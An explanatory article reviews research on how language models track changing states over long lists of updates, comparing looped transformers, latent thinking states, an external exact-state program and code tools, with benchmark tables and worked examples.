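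M²RNN tracked three objects perfectly on lists longer than those in training. This is a limited test, because tracking three objects is still at the solvable level. In hybrid language models with 7 billion weights, M²RNN layers predicted text better than Gated DeltaNet layers, with a recurrent state one third the size. Training remains slow, so Mishra and colleagues also tried replacing only one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer. This kept most of the benefit, had little effect on training speed, and raised scores on a set of long-text tasks by up to 8 points.

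### Running the same layers many times

A looped transformer runs its input through the same block of layers repeatedly. The number of loops can grow with the number of updates, so the single-pass theorem, which requires a fixed depth, doesn't apply. But a model that can run more loops won't necessarily use them well.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, using a version of the cup puzzle in which five people swap colored balls. They trained models on 2 to 10 swaps, gave feedback only on the final arrangement, and ran one loop per swap. The table shows how often the models got all five balls right.

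| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| One looped layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary transformer, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Four wider looped layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |

Looping clearly helped, and enlarging the looped block helped further. But even the best models were close to chance beyond 40 swaps. Extra loops at test time let them handle somewhat longer lists, though they still failed on much longer ones.

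The input format mattered just as much. These results come from lists in which each swap is a single token. When Jung and colleagues spelled out each swap in several tokens, the one-layer model either failed to learn the task or, with a standard position encoding, learned the training lengths perfectly but solved only 0.3% of lists of 11 to 19 swaps. Ordinary language is closer to the second format, so the high scores may be weak evidence of how looped models would handle a story.

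Feedback on only the final answer doesn't constrain what a model does in each loop, so the model may learn a method that works only for short lists. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, instead trained their model to give the arrangement after the first swap in loop 1, after the second in loop 2, and so on. They also rescaled the internal vectors after every loop, because otherwise the numbers can gradually grow or shrink until the layers no longer work properly. They used Qwen2.5 0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, and looped the middle eight.

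After training on lists of up to 32 moves, the model got all five cups right on 95.5% of lists of 512. An earlier looped model, RLT, scored 55.7%. When the same pretrained model was trained to write out its steps instead, it was perfect within the training lengths but scored 0.8% on lists of 512. Some of the latest reasoning models can follow 1,000 swaps, so this failure doesn't apply to all written reasoning, but it shows that a pretrained model can learn to write the steps in a way that depends on length.

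In a related test, Wang and colleagues then removed each part of the method. With the full method, the model remained useful to at least 16 times its training length. This fell to less than 2.2 times without rescaling, and to at most 8 times with feedback on the final answer alone.

The results also varied widely between training runs. The 95.5% is an average over six runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points. A larger Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion weights, averaged 81% accuracy on questions about one cup at 16 times the training length, but at least one run scored 100%.

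The models also have to stop at the right moment, because a few extra loops ruin a correct answer. Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished, which was almost as accurate as telling it the number of moves. The method is slow for a parallel architecture. It takes 512 loops to handle 512 swaps, whereas combining the swaps in pairs would take nine rounds. It also relies on intermediate states during training, although a variant trained only on final answers still reached 85% accuracy at 16 times the training length.

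### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also form intermediate thoughts while it is still reading. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) split the input into short chunks. After each chunk, a small extra network writes a brief thought, such as "tails" after someone flips a coin. Another network compresses the thought into fixed-size vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk. The thought influences everything that follows without making the text longer.

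In this method, the thoughts begin as words and the training data include the correct ones, so the model can train on all the chunks at once. In most hidden-state methods, the correct hidden thoughts are unknown, and the model has to learn them from the final answer.

Amos and colleagues trained a small model on lists of up to 10, 20 or 40 updates and tested it on lists of up to 100. The table compares their method's accuracy with that of an ordinary chain of thought.

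| Longest training list | Light switch, written steps | Light switch, hidden states | Variables, written steps | Variables, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 98% | 7% | 34% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% | 35% | 87% |
| 40 | 64% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

On the light-switch task, two of the scores for written steps are below the 50% expected from guessing, so those models must have been failing systematically. The hidden-state models generalized much better to longer lists, probably because each thought is next to the update it concerns and the model doesn't have to track its position in the list.

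The advantage didn't extend to ordinary word problems. On GSM8K, hidden states gave 42% accuracy and a written chain of thought gave 61%, although the hidden-state model was 2.7 times as fast. The method also needs a person or another model to mark the point in each training problem where each step becomes possible. This is easy for coin flips but harder for problems whose solution doesn't follow the order of the text.

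### Reading events and leaving the state to a program

A program can combine the updates instead of the language model. Lee had models identify each update while a short program kept the state, and calls this combination an exact-state layer. The program stores the current arrangement of five items as one of 120 whole numbers and looks up the effect of each update in a 120-by-120 table. The program is exact, so any error in the final state must come from an update the model misread.

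The layer has two versions. One uses a small trained network to read each update directly from the model's internal vectors. The other, used when those vectors are not accessible, gives the language model the text in pieces and has it list the updates in each.

Without the layer, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters got only 2 of 299 sequences of two rearrangements right. With the first version of the layer, it read every update correctly in 299 of 299 sequences of 43,687 rearrangements. A repeat on another machine gave 298 of 299. In the one failed sequence, the model misread update 278, and the state was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. A later test gave 472 of 473.

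Lee used the second version for the lists of 1,000 room swaps and tested seven models both with and without the program. All seven solved all five lists with it, including four that had solved none without it. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which solved all five either way, the program cut the median time from 136 to 10 seconds and the average cost from 33 to 15 cents. Much of the time saving came from reading the pieces in parallel. Two other models, with 4 billion weights each, solved only three lists each. They misread at most two updates in about 5,000, but a single misreading usually makes the result wrong.

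These lists are very easy to read. A simple pattern-matching program solved all of them in under a millisecond each, without any language model. Lee's tests on less regular text had much weaker results:

- A reader trained on two of the StateBench formats got no final states right on a third, and its accuracy on multiple-choice answers was at chance.
- On 500 freely worded comments from software projects, a specially trained reader identified the recorded change 69% of the time. A method that guessed from how often each value occurred got 61%.
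- On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95% alone and 86% with the layer.

Delegating state tracking thus moves the problem to reading the input, where a change of wording can again cause errors. The layer can limit the effect of these errors by keeping several possible states when the reader is unsure. When Lee replayed 24 recorded errors, this approach prevented the system from labeling any wrong state as exact. But in long sequences, it also left at least 74% of positions without a definite answer.

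### Programs that the model writes

A model with a code tool can write a program to read and apply the updates. Lee compared this approach with the exact-state layer on StateBench problems of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Each cell gives the number of correct answers out of 30.

| Model and level | Alone | Exact-state layer | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, solvable | 17 | 29 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general | 4 | 30 | 30 |
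| GPT-6 Sol, solvable | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, solvable | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, general | 2 | 29 | 24 |

The scores without tools need careful interpretation because Lee limited each response to about 16,000 tokens. At the solvable level, Claude was right on all 17 problems it finished and reached the limit on the other 13, so the limit explains all of its failures there. The two GPT-6 models seldom reached the limit. At the solvable and general levels, they got at most 4 of 30 problems right even with four times the limit and a request for more reasoning, so their failures have another cause.

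Code is less useful when the hard part is understanding the problem. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model reasoned in words, wrote one program, or wrote and ran a program step by step.

| Method | Originals | Altered versions | Right on original, wrong on altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% |
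| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% |
| Program in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% |

Code did not make Claude Haiku 4.5 more robust to new names and numbers. The differences between the methods are small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096), so they don't show that code makes it less robust either. Code did help phi-2, which makes arithmetic errors more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely makes them on problems this easy, so a program has little to correct.

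A program can also run without errors when it is based on a misreading of the problem. In one problem, a man has three pen pals, each of whom sends him two five-page letters a week. He replies in kind and takes six minutes per page, so he spends three hours a week writing 30 pages. When Claude wrote its program in steps, it answered six hours on all eight attempts at the original version, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote. Python returned no error message, so nothing prompted the model to reconsider. Claude got the problem right every time when it wrote a single program or reasoned in words.
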